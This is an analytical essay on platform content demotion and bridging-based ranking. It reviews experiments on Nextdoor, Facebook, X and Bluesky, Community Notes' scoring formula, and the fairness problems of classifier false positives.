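How much each test matters depends on the demotion. A platform can omit notice and individual review when the author would use them to keep doing harm, as a spammer would, or when each demotion affects the author very little. Outside checks then have to be stricter, because authors can no longer report errors themselves. Learned demotion gives an author no rule to dispute, so evidence, equal treatment across groups of authors and outside checks matter most there.

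A demotion needs a good reason, even if its results are good. Demoting everyone who criticises a government might well make a platform calmer, but that would not justify it. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) argue similarly that efficiency and accuracy are not enough to make public authorities' use of machine learning legitimate.

### The tests applied to one post

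In a hypothetical case, a platform responds to a measles outbreak by training a classifier to find posts that discourage vaccination, and it multiplies those posts' ranking scores by 0.4. The platform publicly states only that it reduces "misleading health content". A nurse writes that two children at her clinic had a fever after the injection, that this is common and soon passes, and that the clinic will stay open late all week for worried parents. The classifier flags her post. It reaches 300 people instead of her usual 1,000, and the platform doesn't tell her.

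The platform had published a rule, but the nurse could not have guessed that it would cover an accurate post encouraging parents to come in. The platform also cannot justify the demotion to her. It could tell her that the classifier scored her post at 0.82, but a justification would have to identify something misleading in the post. Nothing in it was misleading, so the demotion was a mistake under the platform's own rule.

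Suppose a trial found that users saw 40% fewer false claims about vaccines, but that 30 of every 100 flagged posts were accurate. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends partly on who wrote the accurate posts. If many came from nurses and doctors answering parents' questions, the platform is demoting some of the best replies to the rumours it wants to stop.

A newspaper posted the same report and kept its full reach, because the platform exempts large accounts from the classifier. The demotion of the nurse's post therefore fails the equal-treatment test, whatever the trial showed. Facebook had a similar programme, XCheck, which exempted high-profile accounts from routine moderation to avoid scandals, according to Leerssen.

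The platform might defend its silence by comparing the case with spam. Some opponents of vaccination would reword their claims if they knew about the classifier, which is a reason to keep its trigger phrases secret, but a poor reason to hide the demotion from the nurse, who is taking part in a public debate about health and has nothing to evade.

The nurse suspects a problem and writes to the appeals team, but it can restore only deleted posts. Researchers can't help her either, since the platform publishes the total number of demoted posts with no breakdown by topic, language or type of account.

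The aim is good, and the rule may be worth keeping if the trial's results hold up, but this demotion was illegitimate. The platform could fix most of the problems by narrowing the rule's wording, ending the exemption for large accounts, notifying authors, letting reviewers restore scores, and letting researchers examine a sample of flagged posts. Reviewers would also have to work quickly, because the clinic's late hours last only a week and parents need to see the post before they end.

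## Checking whether demotion achieves its aim

Assessing a demotion requires knowing what the platform meant it to change, for whom, and how the result was measured. A platform that hides insults may want to spare the people who would have read them. It may also hope that authors will write fewer insults, or that political opponents will come to dislike each other less. A filter can spare readers without changing how authors write, so a claim that it "works" is unclear unless it specifies the aim.

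Each aim of demotion needs its own measurement. Researchers can tell whether the filter spares readers by counting what people see. To learn whether it discourages authors, they have to follow authors whose posts were demoted. To learn whether hostility falls, they have to ask people how they feel. Experiments on Nextdoor, Facebook, X and Bluesky have each covered part of this.

### Two trials on Nextdoor

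In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, David Grüning and Matthew Katsaros report two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network whose members join with their real names and home addresses. Each trial involved 100,000 members, and Nextdoor hid offensive content from half of them and left it visible to the rest. The company built the filters and supplied the data, while Grüning and Katsaros controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

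The first trial, in the United States in 2022, covered comments. Nextdoor filtered a comment only if a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Members could switch the filter off for any post, but did so in under 1% of the cases where they saw the option. The filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because many people had read the comments before anyone reported them. For about one filtered comment in fifty, Nextdoor took more than a week to hide it.

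In the second trial, which began in November 2023 in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, Nextdoor acted without waiting for reports. It sent new English-language posts and comments to Perspective, a free Google service that scores text from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. Nextdoor removed anything that scored 0.70 or more from the test group's newsfeed and withheld notifications about such posts. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

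Over the next 60 days, the test group showed no significant change in how often they visited, how much they read or how much they wrote, compared with the other members. They also didn't write less offensive content. The one exception was the average toxicity of the comments they read, which fell by 4.8% in the test group and by 2.6% among the others. The first trial, which used a much weaker filter, also found no significant effect beyond the fall in views.

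### What the null results exclude

The trials are good evidence that platforms don't lose a large part of their audience when provocative posts disappear, which platforms often worry about. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect differences as small as 0.02 standard deviations, a measure of how much members differ from one another. For visits in the second trial, that is about 7% of the average.

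The same calculation gives a weaker result for offensive writing. Very few members write offensive comments, so a change of 0.02 standard deviations is roughly half the average number of such comments. If the filter had cut offensive comments by a quarter, the trial would probably have missed it.

Most members also had little for the filter to hide. In a subsample of 40,000 people from the second trial, 37,172 had seen no offensive post or comment in the previous 30 days. Only about one in 1,700 posts viewed by members without the filter scored above the threshold. Removing nearly all of those posts barely altered a typical feed, so there was little reason to expect people to visit more or less often. Grüning and Katsaros looked separately at the 2,828 people who had seen some offensive content and found no change in their behaviour, but only a fairly large effect would show in a group that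 small.

The trials did not test Zuckerberg's claim that demotion would discourage authors from writing borderline posts, because Nextdoor randomised viewers, not authors. An offensive post disappeared from the test group's feeds and stayed in everyone else's, whichever group its author belonged to. Authors in both groups therefore lost the same reach, and differed only in how much offensive content they saw from other people. The trials did test whether seeing less of this content makes people write less of it, and found no sign that it does.

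Grüning and Katsaros attribute the null results to secrecy, since people can't respond to a filter they don't know about. That is plausible, but neither trial could test it, because no authors were told about the filter in either one.

The trials also did not measure attitudes or well-being. Suppose a woman complains about a neighbour's dog and the filter hides an abusive reply from her. She may visit Nextdoor just as often as she otherwise would and still have a better evening. If the aim is to spare readers such replies, the fall in views is the result that matters, and the lack of change in visits does not count against the filter.

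The 95% figure shows only that the filter hid the posts Nextdoor had set it to hide, because the second trial defined "offensive" as a Perspective score of at least 0.70, the same score that triggered the filter. It doesn't show whether readers would have found those posts offensive, or how much abuse scored just below 0.70 and stayed up. A more independent measure was how often members reported posts they had seen. Those reports did not fall measurably, though they were so rare that a real improvement could have gone unnoticed.

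### The end of Perspective

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the second trial with the same classifier. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but service will end on 31 December, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Google stopped handling requests for new access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another system. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who relied on the service as a measuring instrument.

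A platform that wants to copy Nextdoor's filter will need a different model, and it can't assume the same threshold will work. A threshold of 0.70 on another classifier may catch far more or far fewer posts, and the classifier may misclassify different ones. The platform would have to measure the new filter's effects and errors from scratch.

### Deletion and silent hiding on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) tracked what happened to people after Facebook acted against their comments. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, and readers could see it only by changing their settings to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and sent the author a warning.

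The data covered 412 million comments that American adults wrote in the summer of 2022. Facebook had not assigned these penalties at random, so the researchers compared comments just above and just below each threshold. If Facebook deletes comments that score 0.90 or more, a comment at 0.901 is probably much like one at 0.899, but Facebook is far more likely to delete it. If commenters' later behaviour differs sharply between the two sides of the threshold, the deletion probably caused the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

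Deleting a first-time offender's comment reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted in the following week by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 for authors just below the threshold. The reduction was still there after 28 days. These authors also posted about 4.6 fewer comments at first, against an average of 13, but that difference was no longer detectable within three or four weeks. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment also led to fewer violations by other participants.

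Hiding a comment had no significant effect on authors or threads. For first-time offenders, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.011 fewer violations in the following week to 0.026 more, which rules out an effect close to that of deletion. This is better evidence than the Nextdoor trials on whether silent demotion deters authors, and it suggests that demotion does not, at least near the score at which Facebook started hiding comments.

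Notice may have made the difference, but deletion differed from hiding in other ways too. A deleted comment disappeared for everyone, including readers who had chosen to see all comments. Repeat offenders also could not post for 24 hours. Facebook deleted only comments with higher scores, so the study compares people who were warned after writing something close to a threat with people who were not warned after writing something milder. Those two groups might have reacted differently to the same penalty.

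The result for short threads gives further reason for doubt. The other participants broke the rules less often, even though they got no warning and saw no sign that a comment had gone. They may have had one less provocation to respond to, or the warned author may have stopped goading them. If the comment's disappearance alone calmed other people, it may also explain part of the change in the author's behavior.

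Facebook could separate these explanations by continuing to hide the same comments but telling a random half of the commenters. If those commenters then broke fewer rules than the others, the notice would have caused the difference.

Such an experiment would need a better measure of violations than the one Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had. They counted the later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. If an author learned from the warning to phrase threats in ways that Facebook missed, that author would look reformed. Human reviewers could check how much of the improvement was real by reading a sample of later comments without knowing which authors had received notice.

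### Demotion and hostility between parties on X

Other researchers have tested whether ranking changes how people feel about their political opponents. *Affective polarization* is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and asked them how warmly they felt towards the other party. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

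The researchers ran the study without X's involvement. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased judgement of politically charged facts. A post that expressed at least four of them became a target.

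The researchers left the feeds alone for three days and then changed them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed target posts far down the feed for half the participants, who then saw 91% fewer of them than the comparison group. In the other, with 529 people, it added target posts to half the participants' feeds, an average of about eleven a day.

A day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer target posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who had seen more of them felt 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Either result alone would be fragile, since both intervals come close to zero. Together they are more convincing, because feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as the researchers had predicted.

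Participants also answered short questions while scrolling. Those who saw fewer target posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but surveys after the experiment showed no lasting difference in emotions. The researchers detected no change in time spent on X or in how often people liked and reposted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2-degree shift with about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. The shift is still small on a 100-point scale, and nobody knows whether it would last. If a platform demoted these posts permanently, the effect might build up, or people might get used to the calmer feed and feel as they did before. The participants were also unusual, since all of them supported one of the two main parties, used X on a computer and had feeds with at least 5% political content.

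An assessor has to weigh this benefit against the amount of speech affected. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were targets. Some probably endorsed violence, but others may have been angry arguments about things a party had really done. Suppose a voter writes that the other side is lying about a court ruling, that nobody should work with it until it stops, and that its supporters can't be trusted. That post might well express four of the eight attitudes. A platform that used this method for everyone would demote a large share of ordinary political argument to get a change of about two degrees.

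The experiment couldn't measure how authors would respond if X itself demoted their posts. The extension affected only the participants' screens, so authors kept almost all their reach. If X demoted the posts, authors might soften their language, find wording that the model missed, or leave. Any of these would change what readers saw, and perhaps how they felt.

Almost three-quarters of participants said the extension made no difference to their experience of X. That makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also gives some experimental support to Lazar's worry about power over public attention, because a platform could slightly shift people's feelings about a political party without them noticing that their feed had changed.

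### Demoting people instead of posts

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, tested a different approach on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third was meant to reduce the influence of extreme users.

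After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57% more political posts than people with the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). They also came to think their network was more hostile to the other party. The third feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that people with this feed judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, and that after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

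Brady and colleagues found no significant differences in what participants themselves posted, liked or shared. Such activity was rare, and the data could rule out only large changes, which for most kinds of content meant falls of more than about 50 to 70% or rises of more than about 100 to 175%.

Brady told Kellogg Insight that the aim was to reduce the influence of politically extreme users and that "we're not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". According to the technical supplement, however, the third feed lowered political posts that Perspective rated as toxic and raised those it rated as constructive. Its formula also penalised political posts by "super-posters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, but did not include a measure of how extreme anyone's politics were.

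The study therefore can't show what happens when a platform demotes people for extreme views. It also can't show how much the penalty on super-posters achieved, because the feed changed three things at once. If the toxicity penalty produced most of the effect, the platform would have no reason to demote a frequent poster's polite comments. Testing two more feeds, each with only one of the penalties, would help to separate their effects.

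The distinction matters because a penalty on a post is based on something in the post, so the author can dispute the penalty, rewrite the post or delete it. A penalty on a person also affects posts that nobody objects to. If two people publish the same sentence about a new bus timetable and one reaches half as many readers because of who she is, the platform has treated like cases differently, and she can't fix that by rewriting her post.

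Among personal penalties, a limit on frequent posting is easier to defend than a penalty for past violations, such as Meta's. The limit applies to every political view, authors can check it by counting their posts, and in the Bluesky study it reset each day. A penalty for past violations needs more safeguards because one wrong decision can reduce the reach of everything the person posts afterwards. The penalty should expire, and the author should be able to challenge the original finding.

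Demoting speech for political extremity is much harder to justify. Authors could avoid demotion only by changing or hiding their opinions, and the platform would have to decide where the political centre lies. Votes for women were once an extreme demand in most countries. A feed that quietly demoted everyone far from the centre would have hindered that campaign, however politely its supporters wrote.

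Even the limit on frequent posting had a drawback. Brady and colleagues found that super-posters wrote a disproportionate share of toxic posts, but that their posts were also more constructive on average than other users' posts. This is one reason the third feed, whose formula rewarded constructive posts, still showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed. A reporter who covers a council meeting in twelve short updates would start to lose reach after the fifth.

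If the aim is to give people an accurate picture of what others are saying, penalties may be unnecessary. The chronological feed came closest to the actual mix of posts on Bluesky without penalising toxic or frequent posters. But a reviewer of the paper pointed out that people spent far less time on Facebook and Instagram when an earlier experiment gave them chronological feeds. A company may reject that option for commercial reasons, but it should not then present demotion as the only way to make a feed representative.

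### Harmless posts that the classifier flags

The strong Nextdoor filter, the experiment on X and the third Bluesky feed all used a model to decide which posts to push down. Such models also flag some harmless posts (false positives). None of the fifteen measures in the second Nextdoor trial counted the harmless posts that the filter hid.

The supplement to the Bluesky study includes an example of a post that Perspective classed as toxic, probably wrongly. The user had written, in capital letters and with a lot of swearing, that they were delighted because someone had fixed the confusing menus of Blender, a 3D graphics program. The swearing expressed enthusiasm, and it is hard to imagine the post driving anyone out of a discussion.

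Errors like this affect some groups more than others. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research showing that toxicity classifiers may struggle with context and with differences in dialect. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. If the labellers don't know a dialect, they may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, and the classifier will learn the same mistake. Everyone who uses the greeting then risks having their posts shown to fewer people.

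A post's topic can also lead to false positives. A woman who describes what a stranger shouted at her on a train may repeat it word for word. A model that scores posts by their wording will give her account much the same score as the abuse itself. People who often face abuse, and campaigners and journalists who write about it, are therefore more exposed to false positives than people who never need to mention it.

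Even a small error rate can produce many wrong demotions, because harmless posts vastly outnumber toxic ones. Suppose a platform has 10 million posts a day, of which 3% are toxic. Its classifier catches 90% of the toxic posts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. One in ten harmless posts is in a dialect that the classifier handles badly, and it wrongly flags 3% of those.

| Type of post | Posts per day | Demoted | Share demoted |
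|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 300,000 | 270,000 | 90% |
| Harmless, in the dialect | 970,000 | 29,100 | 3% |
| Harmless, all others | 8,730,000 | 67,900 | 0.8% |
| **Total** | **10,000,000** | **367,000** | **3.7%** |

The platform could truthfully say that its classifier is right about 98.7% of posts. But the classifier also demotes 97,000 harmless posts a day, which is 26% of all the posts it demotes. People who write in the dialect produce 10% of the harmless posts but receive 30% of the wrongful demotions.

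The share of demotions that are wrong also depends on how common toxic posts are. If only 0.3% of posts were toxic, the same classifier would catch 27,000 of them and wrongly flag 99,700 harmless ones, so 79% of its demotions would be wrong. A classifier that performs acceptably in a hostile forum may do more harm than good in a polite one. The platform therefore has to measure errors in each place where it uses the classifier, and again when the mix of posts changes.

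An assessor who checked only demoted posts could easily miss the unfairness in this example. In a random sample of 1,000 demotions, about 264 would be mistakes, and only 79 of those would be in the dialect, so mistakes on dialect posts might look like a minor part of the problem. To estimate how many harmless posts each group wrote, the assessor also needs a second sample, drawn from all posts, in which readers who know the dialect judge which are harmless. Combining the samples shows that a harmless post in the dialect is almost four times as likely to lose reach as any other harmless post. Someone who writes five such posts a day would have one wrongly demoted about once a week, compared with once in nearly four weeks for other people who post as often.

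## Ranking by approval across political divides

A platform can rank posts by who approves of them rather than by their wording, favouring those valued by people who usually disagree with each other. Researchers call this method a *bridging algorithm*. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe the goal as greater "mutual understanding and trust across divides". The best-known approach is what they call diverse approval, where a post scores well if people on opposing sides respond well to it.

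The invented posts below show how this differs from counting votes. Half of the platform's users lean left and half lean right.

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 55% | 50% | 0.525 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| C | 100% | 45% | 0.725 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Posts A and B have nearly the same average approval, but the product of the two groups' approval rates is three times as high for B. According to *Community by Design* (2025), Polis, an online consultation tool whose participants vote on each other's statements, ranks by this product. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used a formula based on approval in the least favourable group. C ranks above B by the product but below B by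 the lower approval rate. A platform that announces a bridging algorithm should therefore also publish its formula.

Bridging stops a large group from outvoting a small one. If 80% of users leaned left, 74% of all users would approve of A and only 54% of B, but both bridging formulas would still rank B first.

Bridging is also a form of demotion. When Post B rises, Post A falls, even if A is accurate and nearly everyone on the left found it useful. A newspaper's report that a minister made false expense claims could easily get the same pattern of approval as Post A. Leerssen's test counts only cuts made after scoring, so it would miss this demotion if the platform built bridging into the relevance score.

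Bridging falls between rule-based and learned demotion. Engineers choose the formula deliberately, but it doesn't specify any kind of content to demote, and readers' reactions determine which posts rank lower. A platform can publish the rule in one sentence without making it ineffective. The newspaper still can't tell before publishing whether the minister's supporters will approve of the report, and it can't raise a low score by correcting errors if the report has none.

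### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections and context to posts, is the best-documented bridging algorithm in use. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains that only these contributors can see a new note until the algorithm finds enough agreement among raters who have disagreed in the past. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature that Meta uses instead of outside fact-checkers on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

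X at first showed a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, put the bar at 84%. A note could clear it with votes from one political side if few people from the other side took part. On 28 February 2022 X switched to a model that predicts how each rater will judge each note. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give its basic formula:

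predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + (f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>)

Here μ is the general level of all ratings, i<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater tends to be, and i<sub>n</sub> is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The numbers f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note on a line. Their product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

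The calculation runs as follows:

1. The system counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have given fewer than ten.
2. It adjusts all the terms together until the predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings. Nobody tells it which party a rater supports. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together on the line.
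3. It penalises large values, so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme result. In Andreou and Sirivianos's reconstruction, the penalty on a note's own term is five times as heavy as the penalty on its viewpoint. When viewpoint could explain a note's support, the model therefore tends to credit viewpoint.
4. If the note's own term reaches 0.40, the note qualifies for public display. At −0.08 or below, it counts as not helpful. Anything in between needs more ratings.

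A simplified case shows what the threshold demands. Suppose the general level is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and everyone sits at either −1 or +1 on the line. Ignoring the penalties, the model would give these values to three notes:

| Note | Average rating on one side | Average rating on the other | Viewpoint (f<sub>n</sub>) | Own term (i<sub>n</sub>) | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
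| First | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | No |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.225 | No |
| Third | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Yes |

The first two notes have the same approval as Posts A and B, and both fail here. Community Notes estimates what a note's rating would be if viewpoint played no part, rather than multiplying the two sides' approval, and sets a high threshold for that estimate. In this example the two sides' ratings must average at least 0.70, so a note that one side supports unanimously still needs a rating of at least 0.40 from the other. Adding raters from the favourable side doesn't help. If that side made up 80 of 100 raters, the first note's average rating would rise to 0.74, but its own term would stay at 0.20.

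The live system also rejects notes whose viewpoint lies 0.5 or more from the middle, filters out some raters, and runs extra versions of the model for particular topics and groups. In November 2025, after critics called the system slow, X announced a trial of a new way to combine scores, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check its decisions on notes in a way they can't check its main feed. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted an earlier set of ratings and compared the results with X's decisions. In pairs of one note X had published and one it had rated unhelpful, their estimate ranked the published note higher 99.3% of the time. But X keeps only the newest data online. The June 2026 file behind their main analysis is no longer available, so researchers who didn't save it can't repeat that analysis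 exactly. A file from three weeks later yielded about a quarter as many usable ratings.

### The notes that readers don't see

By June 2026, X was publicly showing 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes that had enough ratings for Andreou and Sirivianos to score. The rest included poor or unnecessary notes and some that might still qualify later, so the figure doesn't measure how many good notes go unshown. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier findings that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note display one, and that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post. A post on X typically gets half its reposts within about six hours.

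The share of published notes varies widely by topic. Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to sort notes by topic, a method that favoured English and assigned a topic to about a fifth of the notes.

| Topic | Share of scored notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
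| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

People of all parties dislike being swindled, so they can agree on a note about a fake cryptocurrency giveaway. Notes about immigration may also be worse on average, or their writers may dispute opinions instead of correcting facts. We can't tell these explanations apart from the table, but it shows that Community Notes helps readers least on some of the subjects they argue about most.

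AI may change these numbers. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that 18.0% of their notes were shown publicly, more than double the rate for notes by people. The AI accounts may write more acceptable notes, or they may pick easier targets such as scams.

X places raters on a single line, which can also hide part of a disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second line, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Suppose a note cites a health agency's figures. Raters who trust the agency find the note helpful and those who distrust it don't, whether they are on the left or the right. The note then has support from both sides of the party divide, even though raters are split by their trust in the agency.

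X seldom publishes notes like this. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement along the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second line to the model wouldn't by itself get more of the notes that divide people along it published, because those notes' own terms would stay low. X would have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough, or whether a note must also persuade people who distrust its sources.

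In smaller languages, the main obstacle to publishing notes is a shortage of raters. A typical Greek note receives 19 ratings, compared with 37 for notes overall, and X publishes 7.76% of Greek notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek rate at 11.68%, close to the overall figure. Recruiting more Greek raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

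Requiring agreement also gives each side something like a veto, because either can block a note by voting against it, while publishing one takes support from both. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted a post by an account called Shadow of Ezra. The note became public within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and after about a day it lost its public status. Other raters might have turned against the note anyway, but the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty similar appeals.

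### Whether bridging changed the raters

Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from before and after the 2022 switch to see whether contributors behaved differently. After the switch, contributors divided less neatly into two opposing camps, with an index of that division falling from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Both changes also appeared among people who contributed in both periods.

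This fits the idea that contributors stopped voting along party lines once doing so no longer benefited them, but it doesn't prove it, because the pool of contributors was growing and other things on the platform were changing. It is also unclear whether the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators read 160 of them and rated the later notes higher on average, but the small difference could have been chance. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm under the feature's original name, has more direct evidence. In its surveys, people of different political affiliations found notes chosen by bridging more helpful than those chosen by a simpler method.

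### Three ways to calculate a bridging score

Community Notes can wait for votes, but a feed has to rank a post within seconds of publication, before anyone has reacted. Platforms that want to use bridging in a feed may therefore need to predict which posts will win approval across political divides. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested two ways to do this, one using classifiers and the other using a language model's predictions about readers.

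| Basis of the score | Example | What a platform should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by opposing groups | Community Notes | Enough people from each group rated the item, and the groups reflect a real disagreement |
| A classifier for qualities such as curiosity or compassion | Perspective's experimental "bridging" scores | High-scoring posts really have these qualities, whatever the dialect or topic |
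| A language model's guess | GPT-4o-mini rating posts on behalf of both parties | Real supporters of both parties react as the model predicts |

When a platform ranks posts by actual approval, an author who loses reach can at least learn that people on one side read the post and didn't value it. Outsiders can recount the votes if the platform releases them. They can also question how the platform formed the groups, as Andreou and Sirivianos did.

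A classifier scores the post itself, so the post's author can dispute the result. Google trained the Perspective classifiers on people's ratings of 11,973 online comments. A classifier may not measure what its name suggests. Stray and colleagues dropped a "nuance" classifier after finding that it mostly responded to the length of a comment. Even an accurate classifier wouldn't show that a post appeals to both sides. A compassionate post about refugees may appeal to only one side, while a father's furious post about the hospital that failed his son may move people on both sides without showing any curiosity.

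The language model's prediction is the hardest of the three to defend. Stray and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post. A post counted as bridging if it scored at least 3 for both. The team did not systematically check these ratings against those of real Republicans and Democrats. An author could therefore lose reach because the model relied on a stereotype of a party's supporters and predicted a reaction that none of them had. A platform could test the predictions fairly cheaply by asking a few hundred people from each party to rate a sample of posts.

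### Five rankers on three platforms

In a study published in March 2026, Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and changed their feeds through a browser extension. The study ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants got one of five new rankers or, in the control group, the platforms' own ranking.

Two rankers only reordered existing content, using the Perspective classifiers. One, Uprank Bridging, promoted posts and comments with constructive qualities, and the other also demoted those with insults or moral outrage. Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that GPT-4o-mini predicted both parties would value. Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a post in which a well-known liberal expressed doubts about immigration. Add News inserted articles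 from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings.

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combined feelings towards each party with comfort about having friends in it. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale, although this change alone wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own by about the same amount, so part of the narrowing may come from disappointment with their own side. Piccardi and colleagues found a 2-degree effect on X, but they measured only warmth towards opponents, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

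| Ranker | Change in polarization (standard deviations) | Change in daily minutes on X | Change in reported experience (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | +0.48* | −0.016 |
| Add News | −0.044* | +0.19 | −0.068* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36* | −0.064* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.51* | −0.010 |

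*An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Only two of the five rankers, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and "Add News", significantly reduced polarization on their own. The estimates are too imprecise to show that these two worked better than the others. Stray and colleagues note that all five estimates point in the same direction, which suggests that many approaches might work. But all five rankers were compared with the same control group, so if polarization rose in that group by chance, every ranker would look effective.

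On average, the new rankers increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day, about a tenth of the time participants spent there on their computers. They reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.20. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. General trust in other people rose slightly, but there was no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

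Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the original idea of bridging, cut time spent on X by about a sixth. The paper's subtitle, which describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", therefore fits the average on X but not this ranker. A company that adopted Diverse Approval might lose some business on X for an effect on polarization that the study couldn't detect.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues that the benefits would grow if a platform adopted such rankers itself. The trial's browser extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users might also share less divisive material, and politicians and journalists might write differently if doing so brought them more readers. These last two expectations are reasonable, but the trial couldn't test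 them. Some members of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, where people who post could in principle respond to the new ranking.

Although the trial was large, it didn't test ranking by actual approval from opposing groups, because none of the five rankers used such votes. Of the two rankers that succeeded individually, one demoted hostile posts as well as promoting constructive ones, and the other added news. The results support the idea that a different feed can make people slightly less hostile, but they provide little evidence about whether a feed that worked like Community Notes would do so.

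### When controversial topics sink

A feed that ranked everything by approval across the divide might treat topics as unevenly as Community Notes does. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple bridging formula could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but could also push down links about controversial topics. Thorburn also co-wrote *Bridging Systems*, so the warning comes partly from an advocate of the method.

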